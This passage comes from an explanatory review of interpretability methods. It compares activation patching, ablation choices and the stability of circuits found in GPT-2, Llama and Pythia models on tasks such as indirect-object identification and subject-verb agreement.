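Head 0.10 normally attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition. Wang and colleagues found that this head helps with the task. When Zhang and Nanda used noise, with probability or KL divergence as the metric, they detected it as a harmful head. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, possibly because the head is in the first layer and reads the noisy vectors directly.

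They also measured where the name movers attend. On clean prompts, these heads' attention to "Mary" averages 0.58. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" produces the same pattern with the names exchanged. With noise, attention to "Mary" falls to 0.26, and attention to "John" is 0.21. This is weak evidence of damage by itself, because an undamaged model might well divide its attention between the two names if it had no information about which one was repeated.

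The third and more telling observation comes from restoring the S-inhibition heads. These heads largely determine where the name movers attend, so restoring them should repair the behaviour. Doing so gave a normalised logit difference of 1.04 after token replacement, slightly more than full recovery, but only 0.49 after noise. Zhang and Nanda speculate that noise also corrupts information that reaches the name movers by other routes, which the restored heads cannot correct.

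A weakness of this comparison is that the two corruptions differ in the information they give the model as well as in how natural they are. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a clear signal for the opposite answer, whereas noise mostly removes a signal. A better control for noise would be a real sentence with an unrelated third name, such as "John and Mary ... Alice", which also removes the repetition without pointing to another answer.

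Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement whenever possible. They keep noise as an alternative for prompts where no analogous token exists or the tokens don't line up.

### Restoring several layers at once

The peak in factual recall also depends on how many activations the experimenter replaces together. Meng and colleagues restored a sliding window of neighbouring layers because restoring single layers had very small effects. Zhang and Nanda checked whether the window's effect is just the sum of those small effects. For a window centred on layer 4, for example, they patched layers 2 to 6 one at a time and compared the sum of their effects with the effect of restoring all five together.

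| Layers restored together | Peak relative to the summed single-layer effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 times |
| 5 | 1.75 times |
| 10 | 1.59 times |

These figures use Gaussian noise and probability, as in the original study. When Zhang and Nanda patched single layers, they saw only a fairly weak peak at layer 15.

Part of the excess could come from the metric. Suppose the right answer starts at a probability of 1% and each of five layers adds 0.5 to its logit. Restoring one layer raises the probability by about 0.64 percentage points, so the five separate effects add up to 3.2 points. Restoring all five adds 2.5 to the logit and raises the probability by about 10 points. The joint effect is about three times the sum, even though the layers don't interact.

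This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across metrics, including logit difference. They suggest two other causes. A restored window may stop corrupted information from flowing between its layers, or the layers may jointly perform a step that none of them can perform alone. In either case, the effect comes from the whole window, so a peak at layer 16 doesn't show that layer 16 itself is responsible. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only when the individual effects are small.

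### Zeros, averages and borrowed activations

Instead of corrupting the input, an experimenter can overwrite a component's activation directly. Suppose a component outputs 10 when "John" is the repeated name and 12 when "Mary" is, and later layers rely on that number. On a prompt that repeats "John", the common replacements have different consequences:

- Zero ablation writes 0, which the later layers have never received from this component.
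- Mean ablation writes 11, the average over many prompts. The value no longer favours either name, but it keeps whatever the two cases have in common.
- Resample ablation writes the value from another prompt. If that prompt repeats "Mary", the value is 12, and the later layers receive a clear but wrong message.

Mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across the chosen prompts, as Miller and colleagues explain, while zero ablation also deletes information that stays constant. Zero ablation is off-distribution by construction, according to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library that adapts patching to models that score other models' answers. The mean can also be a value that the component never produces, such as a mean of 0 when every output is −1 or 1.

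Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm a model. Deletion removes information that the later layers need. Spoofing inserts information that makes the model treat the input as a different input, or that contradicts what other components report. Only deletion measures how much the model needs the component, so Li and Janson look for the replacement that causes the least spoofing. They define the optimal constant for a component *A* as

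*a*\* = arg min over *a* of E[ *L*( *M*(*x*, *A* = *a*), *M*(*x*) ) ]

where *M*(*x*) is the full model's output on prompt *x*, *M*(*x*, *A* = *a*) is its output when *a* overwrites the component, *L* is a loss that grows as the two outputs diverge, and E is the average over prompts. They start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent.

No replacement that ignores the current prompt can have a lower expected loss than this constant. Zero and mean ablation also use constants, so they can't do better than the best one. Resample ablation chooses its value at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses from many constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one.

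Li and Janson measured the loss from ablating each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They compared each ranking of components with the one from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with new, unrelated names.

| Replacement | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this replacement (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
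|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Activation from a random IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation causes about nine times as much loss as replacing the activation with the optimal constant, so most of that loss comes from spoofing. The correlations matter more for exploratory patching, because a uniform change in scale would leave the ranking of components intact. Zero ablation changed the ranking much more than any other replacement did.

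The choice of replacement also affects how close a finished circuit seems to the best possible for its size. Li and Janson compared the hand-built IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues with circuits found by an optimisation algorithm. When they used optimal ablation for everything outside the circuit, the best automatic circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-built one. With the other replacements, automatic circuits with fewer edges had 84% to 85% less loss.

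Li and Janson take this as support for their method, since careful manual work presumably found the important parts. The argument is reasonable, but the low losses alone are weak evidence because the method is designed to minimise loss. The trained constants may also help lower the loss themselves, for example by steering the model towards names in general. Li and Janson acknowledge that every possible constant may convey at least some information.

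Li and Janson also used optimal constants instead of noise to corrupt the subject in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the optimal constant, while the highest peak with noise was 20.2%. For windows centred around layers 15 to 23, which seem to matter little, the average recovery was 1.7% with the optimal constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore gave the flatter map here, whereas it gave the less flat map for MLP layers when Zhang and Nanda compared it with token replacement. However, Li and Janson trained the constant to suit the component they restored, so different cells of the map can come from different corrupted inputs.

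### How the IOI circuit's score moves

Wang and colleagues got their figure of 87% by overwriting whole heads (nodes) with mean activations, and they treated a head as part of the circuit only at the token positions where they thought it mattered. Miller and colleagues changed these settings and recomputed the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers.

| Change to the test | Effect on the percentage |
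|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | substantially higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of the mean | lower |
| Ablate without regard to the circuit's token positions | lower |
| Compute the mean over more prompts | higher |

The drop from mean to resample ablation was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges. The last row concerns the number of sentences used to compute each mean. Wang and colleagues used about seven per template, and the circuit's score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues increased the number.

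Ablating edges removes more of the model than ablating nodes does, because it also cuts any connections between the circuit's heads that aren't part of the proposed circuit. A higher score after ablating edges suggests that some of those connections were pushing the model away from the right answer, but it doesn't show that the circuit is more complete.

Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit made of edges at particular positions should be tested on edges at those positions. That test best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, but it gave a median score well over 100%. The well-known 87% therefore depends partly on using a test less specific than the claim it supports.

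Other circuits gave similar results. For the docstring circuit, replacing edge activations with means gave much better scores than replacing them with activations from another prompt. Restricting the circuit to its token positions lowered the scores, which suggests that relevant computation happens at positions the circuit omits. For the circuit that recalls an athlete's sport, accuracy differed dramatically between the two kinds of replacement. This doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to find where recall happens.

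### One program with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so when two ablations disagree, it is hard to tell whether either is wrong. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. At each position, their X-Proportion model outputs the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

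Only the input, one MLP layer, one attention head and the output matter in this model. The attention head receives information from the MLP layer and directly from the input. According to the program, the head uses the direct connection only to get each character's position.

Position doesn't depend on which letters the input contains. If the experimenter patches the direct connection with an activation from another input, the position information arrives unchanged and the model works as before, so the connection doesn't count as part of the circuit. If the experimenter writes zeros instead, the position information is lost and the model fails, so the connection does count. Both answers are correct, because finding the position is taken as given in the first test but counts as part of the task in the second.

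The distinction had already affected an evaluation by Conmy and colleagues, who tested three circuit-discovery algorithms on this model and a second compiled one. They counted an edge as correct if the model needs it under zero ablation, but the algorithms used or approximated resample ablation, and all three appeared to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used the resample circuit as the correct answer and ran all three algorithms on edges, each recovered it perfectly.

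The same choice arises in the IOI task. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that determines whether the model outputs a name at all, and mean ablation for those who take that mechanism as given.

### The replacement in newer models

Méloux and colleagues compared replacements in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 2024 model. They found circuits with edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which uses gradients to quickly estimate the effect of patching each edge. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Only the replacement differs between the rows below. The numbers of shared edges are calculated from the circuit sizes and the index.

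| Model and task | Replacements compared | Edges in each circuit | Shared edges | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | corrupted prompt; mean | 20; 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | mean; mean for each position | 20; 21 | 18 | 0.78 |
| Llama, greater-than | corrupted prompt; mean | 16; 28 | 16 | 0.57 |
| Llama, subject-verb agreement | corrupted prompt; mean | 25; 24 | 24 | 0.96 |
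| Llama, IOI | mean; mean for each position | 7; 6 | 2 | 0.18 |

The overlap of 0.57 for the greater-than task is less serious than it looks, because mean ablation added 12 edges to the smaller circuit and removed none. The overlap of 0.18 for IOI reflects a real disagreement about which edges matter, but it is weak evidence about the model's mechanism because neither circuit reproduces the model well. Their answers differed from the full model's on 72% and 82% of prompts.

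### How much noise to add

An experimenter who uses noise must also choose its strength. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the method is highly sensitive to this choice, and that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model may still produce the right answer. A patch would then have little to restore.

Méloux and colleagues tested nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. At each amplitude, they found circuits using different random draws of noise and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. The index's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean) peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2. Near that value, some pairs of circuits overlapped much more than others, so a circuit found from a single draw of noise would be especially unreliable.

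In Méloux and colleagues' interpretation, a small amplitude tests which components respond to a small deviation in the input, and a large amplitude tests which respond to a large one. This explains why the circuits at 0.02 and 2 differ, but not why circuits differ at the same amplitude when only the random draw has changed. Méloux and colleagues advise running the whole sweep, because a component that appears at every amplitude is a better candidate for the core mechanism than one that appears only around 0.2. The 0.2 value applies to GPT-2 small and may not carry over to other models.

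### A different question or a damaged model

Two interventions can give different results even when nothing is off distribution. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this in an idealised model where several components contribute to one yes-or-no decision. For example, suppose the decision is "yes" when a score is positive, and two components each contribute −0.5 on the current input, so the score is −1. On the other input, each would contribute 1.

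- Removing one component's contribution raises the score to −0.5, so the decision stays "no".
- Patching in that component's contribution from the other input raises the score to 0.5, so the decision becomes "yes".

Both components look decisive when patched but dispensable when ablated. The results differ even though neither experiment went wrong, because the size of a patch depends on how much the component's activation differs between the inputs, while the size of an ablation depends on its original activation.

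When real results differ, the experimenter can begin by listing what each replacement preserves. In the X-Proportion model, an activation from another input preserves the position and zeros do not, which fully explains why the two circuits differ. If two replacements remove the same information and still give different results, damage becomes a more plausible explanation. Evidence for damage can come from the model's internal behaviour, such as attention patterns that never occur on real prompts, a helpful head that now appears harmful, or an output that stays wrong after a known intermediate step is restored.

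Zero ablation in a trained model can remove constant information that other replacements keep, and it may also give later layers a value they have never received. If zeros have a large effect and the mean has a small one, the component could be supplying something the task always needs, or the zeros could have disrupted later layers. Li and Janson's optimal constant can help distinguish these explanations. If some fixed value restores normal performance, the model didn't need the component's output to vary with the prompt. If that value is also close to the component's usual activations, the component was probably supplying a constant that zero ablation removed.

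## Does the result hold for other prompts of the same task?

A new set of prompts can change which edges are in a circuit and how well that circuit scores, even when the metric and the kind of corruption are fixed. Some edges appear almost every time, but many others appear only with some sets of prompts. It is harder to tell whether the resulting circuits are separate mechanisms or different pieces of the same one, and two detailed studies from 2026 tend to support opposite answers.

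### Name order and single prompts

IOI prompts come in two name orders, ABBA and BABA, where A is the right answer and B is the repeated name. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is BABA, since the names run John, Mary, John and the answer is Mary. Swapping the first two names makes it ABBA without changing the answer. Miller and colleagues tested Wang and colleagues' circuit on each order separately, using mean ablation of heads as in the original test. The circuit consistently recovered more of the full model's logit difference on BABA prompts, so an overall figure such as 87% depends partly on the mix of the two orders.

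Scores on individual prompts vary much more. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and several prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual sentences. They argue that a good circuit's scores should have low variance across prompts, because otherwise very high scores may offset very low ones in the average. They recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average.

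These tests score a whole circuit, so they don't show that any particular head works differently in ABBA sentences. But they are a reason to compute a head's effect separately for each name order before describing its role in "the IOI task". The tests support the claim that this circuit accounts for the model's average preference, but not the claim that it accounts for each answer.

### What an average hides, and what the bootstrap adds

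A per-prompt effect is the change that a patch causes on one pair of clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose one head has an effect of 0.5 on each of four prompt pairs, and another has effects of 2, 0, 0 and 0. Both average 0.5, but their standard deviations differ because the first head contributes equally on every pair and the second contributes on only one.

The bootstrap estimates how much an average, or a whole circuit, would change with another sample of prompts. From a set of *N* prompts, the experimenter draws *N* with replacement, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear. For example, effects of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 average 0.5. One resample might contain 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.44. Repeating the draw many times gives a spread of averages. For a circuit, the experimenter must repeat the whole analysis on every resample, including the step that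 decides which edges to keep.

A bootstrap only reshuffles the prompts already in the set. If they all use one template, it can't show what would happen with another.

### How much one edge varies

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the effect of a single edge varies across prompts. They patched every edge in GPT-2 small to compute its effect exactly, and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect by multiplying a gradient by the change in activation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

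The paper's text says that the experiment used only IOI, but the caption of its main plot of these scores names the greater-than task. The caption appears to be correct, because the appendix has a separate plot for IOI and the limitations mention exact effects for both tasks. Both plots show the contrast between exact effects and EAP.

EAP's scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects, but their means were smaller by an even larger factor. The approximation therefore makes the scores vary more relative to their size, but not in absolute terms. The ratio of standard deviation to mean also becomes large for any edge whose average effect is close to zero, including edges that don't matter.

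An average can still be useful when the standard deviation is half the mean. Over 100 independent prompts, the standard error is a tenth of the standard deviation, or 5% of the mean. That can be enough to show that a strong edge or head matters, but it is too imprecise for choosing between edges with similar effects. Suppose one edge has a true average effect of 0.102, another has 0.098, and the circuit can include only one of them. With standard errors of 5%, the weaker edge would have the higher measured average in more than a quarter of samples. One dataset is therefore not enough to show that a borderline edge or head belongs to the circuit while another with a similar effect does not.

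### From edges to circuits

Méloux and colleagues then looked at whole circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Their tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to choose a singular or plural verb to match the noun. They found the circuits with EAP-IG, the version of EAP that averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts.

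They changed the prompts in three ways: 100 bootstrap resamples, new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrases. The table gives the mean Jaccard index over pairs of circuits.

| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
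| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Reported average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

Under the bootstrap, only the last combination reaches the overlap of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose as a minimum, and its circuit has a single edge. When circuits are small, a difference of a few edges also changes the index a lot. A Llama circuit for IOI has about seven edges, and two seven-edge circuits that share four edges have an index of 4/10 = 0.40. For the base Llama model, the index averaged 0.39 with a standard deviation of about 0.33, so some pairs of circuits were far more alike than others.

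Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits become less stable in larger models. The IOI rows fit this, but the comparison covers only two model families, and the Llama circuits reproduced the full model poorly on IOI and agreement. Méloux and colleagues also point out that the index treats all edges as equally important, so the most important edges could stay the same while the others change. Low overlap is therefore good evidence against treating one circuit diagram as *the* mechanism, but weaker evidence that the mechanism changes from sample to sample.

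### Why paraphrasing disturbed circuits less than resampling

Rewording the prompts changes a circuit less than drawing a new sample from the same set, which seems odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that particular edges fluctuate with sampling noise, while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in meaning or wording.

The untested agreement task doesn't explain the gap. On the five combinations that all three columns share, the means are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The missing task does explain most of the difference between new datasets and paraphrases in circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. Circuit error averages 0.300 for new datasets and 0.150 for paraphrases, but 0.16 and 0.15 on the five shared combinations.

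The interpretation also has a statistical problem. The bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing fresh datasets, so a resample should shift an average about as much as a new dataset of the same size from the same source would. If new datasets give much steadier circuits, they probably differ from the original by more than chance, for example in size or composition. The circuit errors also suggest this, because chance variation between samples of the same prompts would be unlikely to move the average as far as it moved. On IOI, the Llama circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% to 69% of prompts under the bootstrap, but on only 15% to 22% with new datasets.

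Paraphrasing may also leave much of a dataset unchanged. If every paraphrased version keeps the same names and years, the versions differ only in wording, whereas each bootstrap resample drops over a third of the prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that wording matters less than the choice of names or numbers. A fair comparison would need datasets of equal size, with the wording changed in some and the names or numbers changed in others.

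### A steadier way to score edges

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* distinguishes three forms of variance:

- Resampling variance is the change in a circuit when the prompts are a new batch from the same distribution.
- Rephrasing variance is the change in a circuit when the same task appears in different words.
- Sample-wise variance is the change in a fixed circuit's score from one prompt to the next.

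The paper treats the first as partly a fault of the scoring method, the second as a real property of the model, and the third as largely harmless.

To reduce resampling variance, it proposes conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). Both CEAP and EAP-IG move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in *K* small steps. Let *a_k* be an activation after step *k*, and *g_k* the gradient of the metric with respect to that activation, which gives the rate at which the metric responds to it. The two scores are:

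EAP-IG: (*a_K* − *a*₀) × (*g*₀ + … + *g_{K−1}*) / *K*

CEAP: *g*₀(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + … + *g_{K−1}*(*a_K* − *a_{K−1}*)

EAP-IG gives every gradient the same weight, while CEAP weights each one by how far the activation moved during that step. Suppose one edge's activation goes from 0 to 3 and then to 4, with a gradient of 1 in the first step and 5 in the second. The metric rises by 1 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 8, which is the CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 4 by the average gradient of 3 and gives 12. If a second edge raises the metric by 10 at a constant gradient, both methods give it 10. Patching the second edge would have the larger effect, but EAP-IG ranks the first higher.

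The paper proves that CEAP's score always avoids this mistake when the output is a sum of separate contributions, and that the EAP-IG score does not. In a transformer, later layers also transform those contributions, so the guarantee holds only approximately.

The researchers tested GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on agreement, IOI and greater-than. For each task, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits, one template at a time. CEAP circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG circuits or more, and reproduced the full model about equally well. The theorem doesn't fully explain the greater overlap, because it concerns whether edges are ranked correctly, and a score could rank them wrongly in the same way every time.

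Some of the instability in a claim about one component may therefore come from the estimator, which can be checked with an exact patch of that component. Agreement between CEAP circuits from several batches would rule out one source of doubt about a claimed mechanism, but only within a template.

### Templates with separate circuits

To study rephrasing, the researchers took 1,000 prompts with different templates from one task and used CEAP to find a circuit for each prompt. They chose a circuit size at which the average deviation from perfect faithfulness fell below 0.2. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. They also found template-dependent circuits for IOI and greater-than, and in Pythia-160M.

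This is consistent with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues measured between circuits found on paraphrased datasets. They averaged edge scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, and that average can stay steady even if individual prompts rely on different edges.

Some of the agreement templates require a step that others don't. In "The keys", the noun that determines the verb is the last word, so its number is already available at the position where the model must predict the verb. In "The keys from the cabinets", the model has to carry the number of "keys" past another noun. This extra step may account for some of the separation between circuits, even though a person would call both prompts the same task.

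*Demystifying Variance* concludes that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because the possible templates are endless. It proposes defining a task as the set of prompts for which the model uses the same circuit. The definition would then match what the model does, but "this task has one circuit" would be true by definition and could no longer be a finding.

The researchers also tested whether training a model with very few nonzero weights would force it to use one circuit for all templates. They used small code-writing models, with tasks such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quote mark. The sparser the model, the more the circuits for different templates overlapped. However, circuits for different tasks also overlapped more, and for the quotation task they did so to a comparable extent. The models may have merged their procedures, or they may have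 reused the same few components for several of them.

An experimenter who says that a head supports agreement should therefore report its effect for each template. Claims about the agreement mechanism should also be limited to a specific template, at least until someone shows that the separate circuits perform the same computation.

### Large errors from small effects

The third form of variance looks worst in the raw numbers. *Demystifying Variance* defines unfaithfulness on a prompt as

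*U* = |1 − *Q*_circuit / *Q*_model|

where each *Q* is the change in the metric between the corrupted and the clean prompt. A perfect circuit has *U* = 0. In one agreement template in GPT-2 small, most prompts had low values, but one reached about 20. The researchers had found a separate circuit for each prompt, so averaging over unlike prompts could not be the cause.

Prompts with extreme values usually had a *Q*_model close to zero. Suppose the model's effect on one prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.05. Then *U* is 4, although the gap between them is only 0.04. If the effects on another prompt are 0.8 and 0.6, *U* is only 0.25 but the gap is 0.2. In the data, too, *U* tended to be larger where the model's effect was small, while the gap before division tended to be larger where that effect was large.

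The score of a single prompt can also get worse as the circuit grows. For the extreme prompt, *U* was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to around 80 in a larger circuit. To reduce this noise, the researchers also recorded, for each circuit size, the worst value at that size or any larger size they tested. The trends generally held in every template of the three tasks, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

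Division explains only part of this. On prompts with a small total effect, the edge scores are spread more evenly, so a circuit of fixed size misses a larger share of the effect, even though the amount it misses is small. When the total effect is larger, the scores of the most important edges grow much more than those of the minor ones, a pattern the paper calls selective contribution scaling.

This explanation fits the scores of tens of thousands of percent in the IOI circuit. It is less convincing for the wide spread in the middle half of the IOI prompts, because that range excludes the extremes. A report on the worst case or on a single head should therefore give the gap before division alongside the percentage. An extreme percentage alone is not a counterexample to a proposed mechanism.

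### Rare words, common words and different circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* keeps the task, the template and the kind of corruption fixed and changes only how common the words are. The task is to copy from a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D ... A B C" the model should continue with "D". Each real prompt contains a five-token prefix, the target, ten unrelated tokens and the prefix again. The corrupted prompt has random tokens of similar frequency in place of the repeated prefix.

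The researchers sorted lowercase words into four bands by how often each occurs in the Pythia models' training text, and matched the distribution of word length across the bands. A fifth, control condition drew on all four bands in proportion to natural frequency. For each condition, they built three independent datasets and found a circuit on each using ACDC, an algorithm that removes an edge if patching it changes the output by less than a set threshold. They did this for five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

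The first two numeric columns in the table below give the mean Jaccard index for pairs of circuits from the same condition and for pairs from different conditions. The last two give results from a transfer test, which is explained after the table.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy gain, own condition | Accuracy gain, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
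| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

Changing the word frequency lowered the overlap between circuits by only 0.013 to 0.032, though the difference was statistically reliable in every model. Most of the disagreement appeared even when the researchers repeated the analysis with new words of the same frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were consistently larger than circuits for common ones.

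Of the edges that appeared in only one of the five conditions, 87% to 93% turned up in just one of that condition's three circuits, while 57% to 82% of the edges common to all five conditions turned up in all three. The many differences between one circuit for rare words and one for common words are therefore weak evidence that the model handles them separately.

### Do the different circuits compute the same thing?

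For the transfer test, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges specific to one condition. The added edges raised accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own condition, while the same number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points. If the edges added for rare words performed a computation specific to rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words.

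A looser core, made of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit in every model above 70M parameters. ACDC seems to select among partly interchangeable routes, so few edges appear in all five conditions even though the circuits share most of their computation.

The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence about the mechanism than it looks, because they report the result at the layer where the patch worked best, which was the last layer in two of those four models and a late one in the other two. By then the residual stream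 may already hold the finished answer, however the model arrived at it.

A control experiment makes the transfer test more convincing. The researchers trained small transformers on a task where one cue meant copying from the prompt and another meant using a fixed, memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The overlap was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

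Some results qualify the claim of a single mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Condition-specific edges also kept a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in their own condition. Checks with zero and mean ablation don't rule out a modest specialisation. The advantage nearly disappeared with zero ablation, but in the three largest models this method had reduced accuracy to near chance, leaving little room for a difference. With mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant, although the estimate for Pythia-1B grew from 2.8 to 6.9 points.

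A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results for transfer. Edges specific to one band helped in other bands 94% to 99% as much as in their own, and the advantage in their own band was statistically reliable only for Pythia-410M, at 1.9 points. Circuits for rare nouns were not systematically larger this time, so that pattern is probably specific to the copying task.

A circuit can also seem more complete when the test is less strict. Accuracy was 22 to 85 points higher when the researchers kept every outgoing connection of each component in the strict core than when they kept only the selected edges. Testing whole components can therefore make an incomplete set of edges look sufficient.

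Frequency did have one clear effect inside the model: predictions settled on the final answer later for rare words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common words (61% to 72%). This happened in both the full models and the circuits, so the same mechanism may take longer with rare words.

The results support claims about single heads better than claims about single edges. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads that attended from the last position to the answer, as copying requires, belonged to the strict core. An edge that appears in one circuit may be only one of several usable routes, and only repeated analyses can show whether it is stable. Showing that two circuits are different mechanisms requires a transfer test as well as low overlap. Even successful transfer doesn't show that the mechanisms are the same, since different computations can produce the same answers.

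The study didn't vary templates, so it can't show that the separate template circuits in *Demystifying Variance* are also interchangeable. One subject-verb agreement case in that paper suggests they aren't. The researchers found a circuit on one prompt and patched it on another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. Transfer tests across many templates could show how often this happens.

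## Does the result change when the patch runs the other way?

Noising and denoising the same component on the same two prompts can give very different effects. For some heads in the IOI circuit, one effect is among the largest in the model and the other is close to zero. The rest of the model starts from its clean state in noising and from its corrupted state in denoising, so the two effects differ whenever the component's contribution depends on that state.

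### A model with two components

Suppose a metric *y* depends on two components, A and B. Each takes the value 1 when its activation comes from the clean run and 0 when it comes from the corrupted run:

*y* = *a*A + *b*B + *c*AB

Here *a* and *b* are what each component contributes by itself, and *c* is the extra contribution when both are clean. The clean run scores *a* + *b* + *c* and the corrupted run scores 0.

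- Noising A leaves B clean. The score falls from *a* + *b* + *c* to *b*, a drop of *a* + *c*.
- Denoising A leaves B corrupted. The score rises from 0 to *a*.

The gap between the two effects is *c*, the interaction. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with an AND gate, which needs both inputs, and an OR gate, which needs only one.

| Case | *a* | *b* | *c* | Effect of noising A | Effect of denoising A |
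|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR gate | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

By symmetry, the same holds for B. Noising therefore finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. (Heimersheim and Nanda's passage on the OR gate swaps the two terms in places.)

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive the same gap for a real transformer. B then stands for everything that reaches later layers without passing through A, including the residual stream and the other heads in A's layer. The interaction is the clean score minus the denoised score minus the noised score plus the corrupted score. In the two-component model, this equals (*a* + *b* + *c*) − *a* − *b* + 0 = *c*. Anyone who has patched a component in both directions can therefore compute its interaction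 without running the model again.

### The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" if it receives both words. No other component affects the completion. The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

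Noising reveals every part of this circuit, because corrupting either word, the head or the neuron is enough to lose the prediction "Prize". Denoising one part at a time reveals only the neuron. Restoring the head brings "Nobel" to the second position, but the word there is still a random one, so the neuron stays inactive. Restoring the neuron works because its stored activation comes from a run in which it had received both words.

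A successful denoising patch thus identifies a cross-section of the circuit, a set of parts that together carry everything the later computation needs. The neuron is one cross-section. The connection from "Nobel" to the head and the connection from "Peace" to the neuron form another, and restoring both at once brings back "Prize". To keep "Prize" while noising everything else, the experimenter has to leave these two connections clean and also the one from the head to the neuron. In a plain chain, where each part takes input only from the part before it, every link is a cross-section, and patching in either direction finds all of them.

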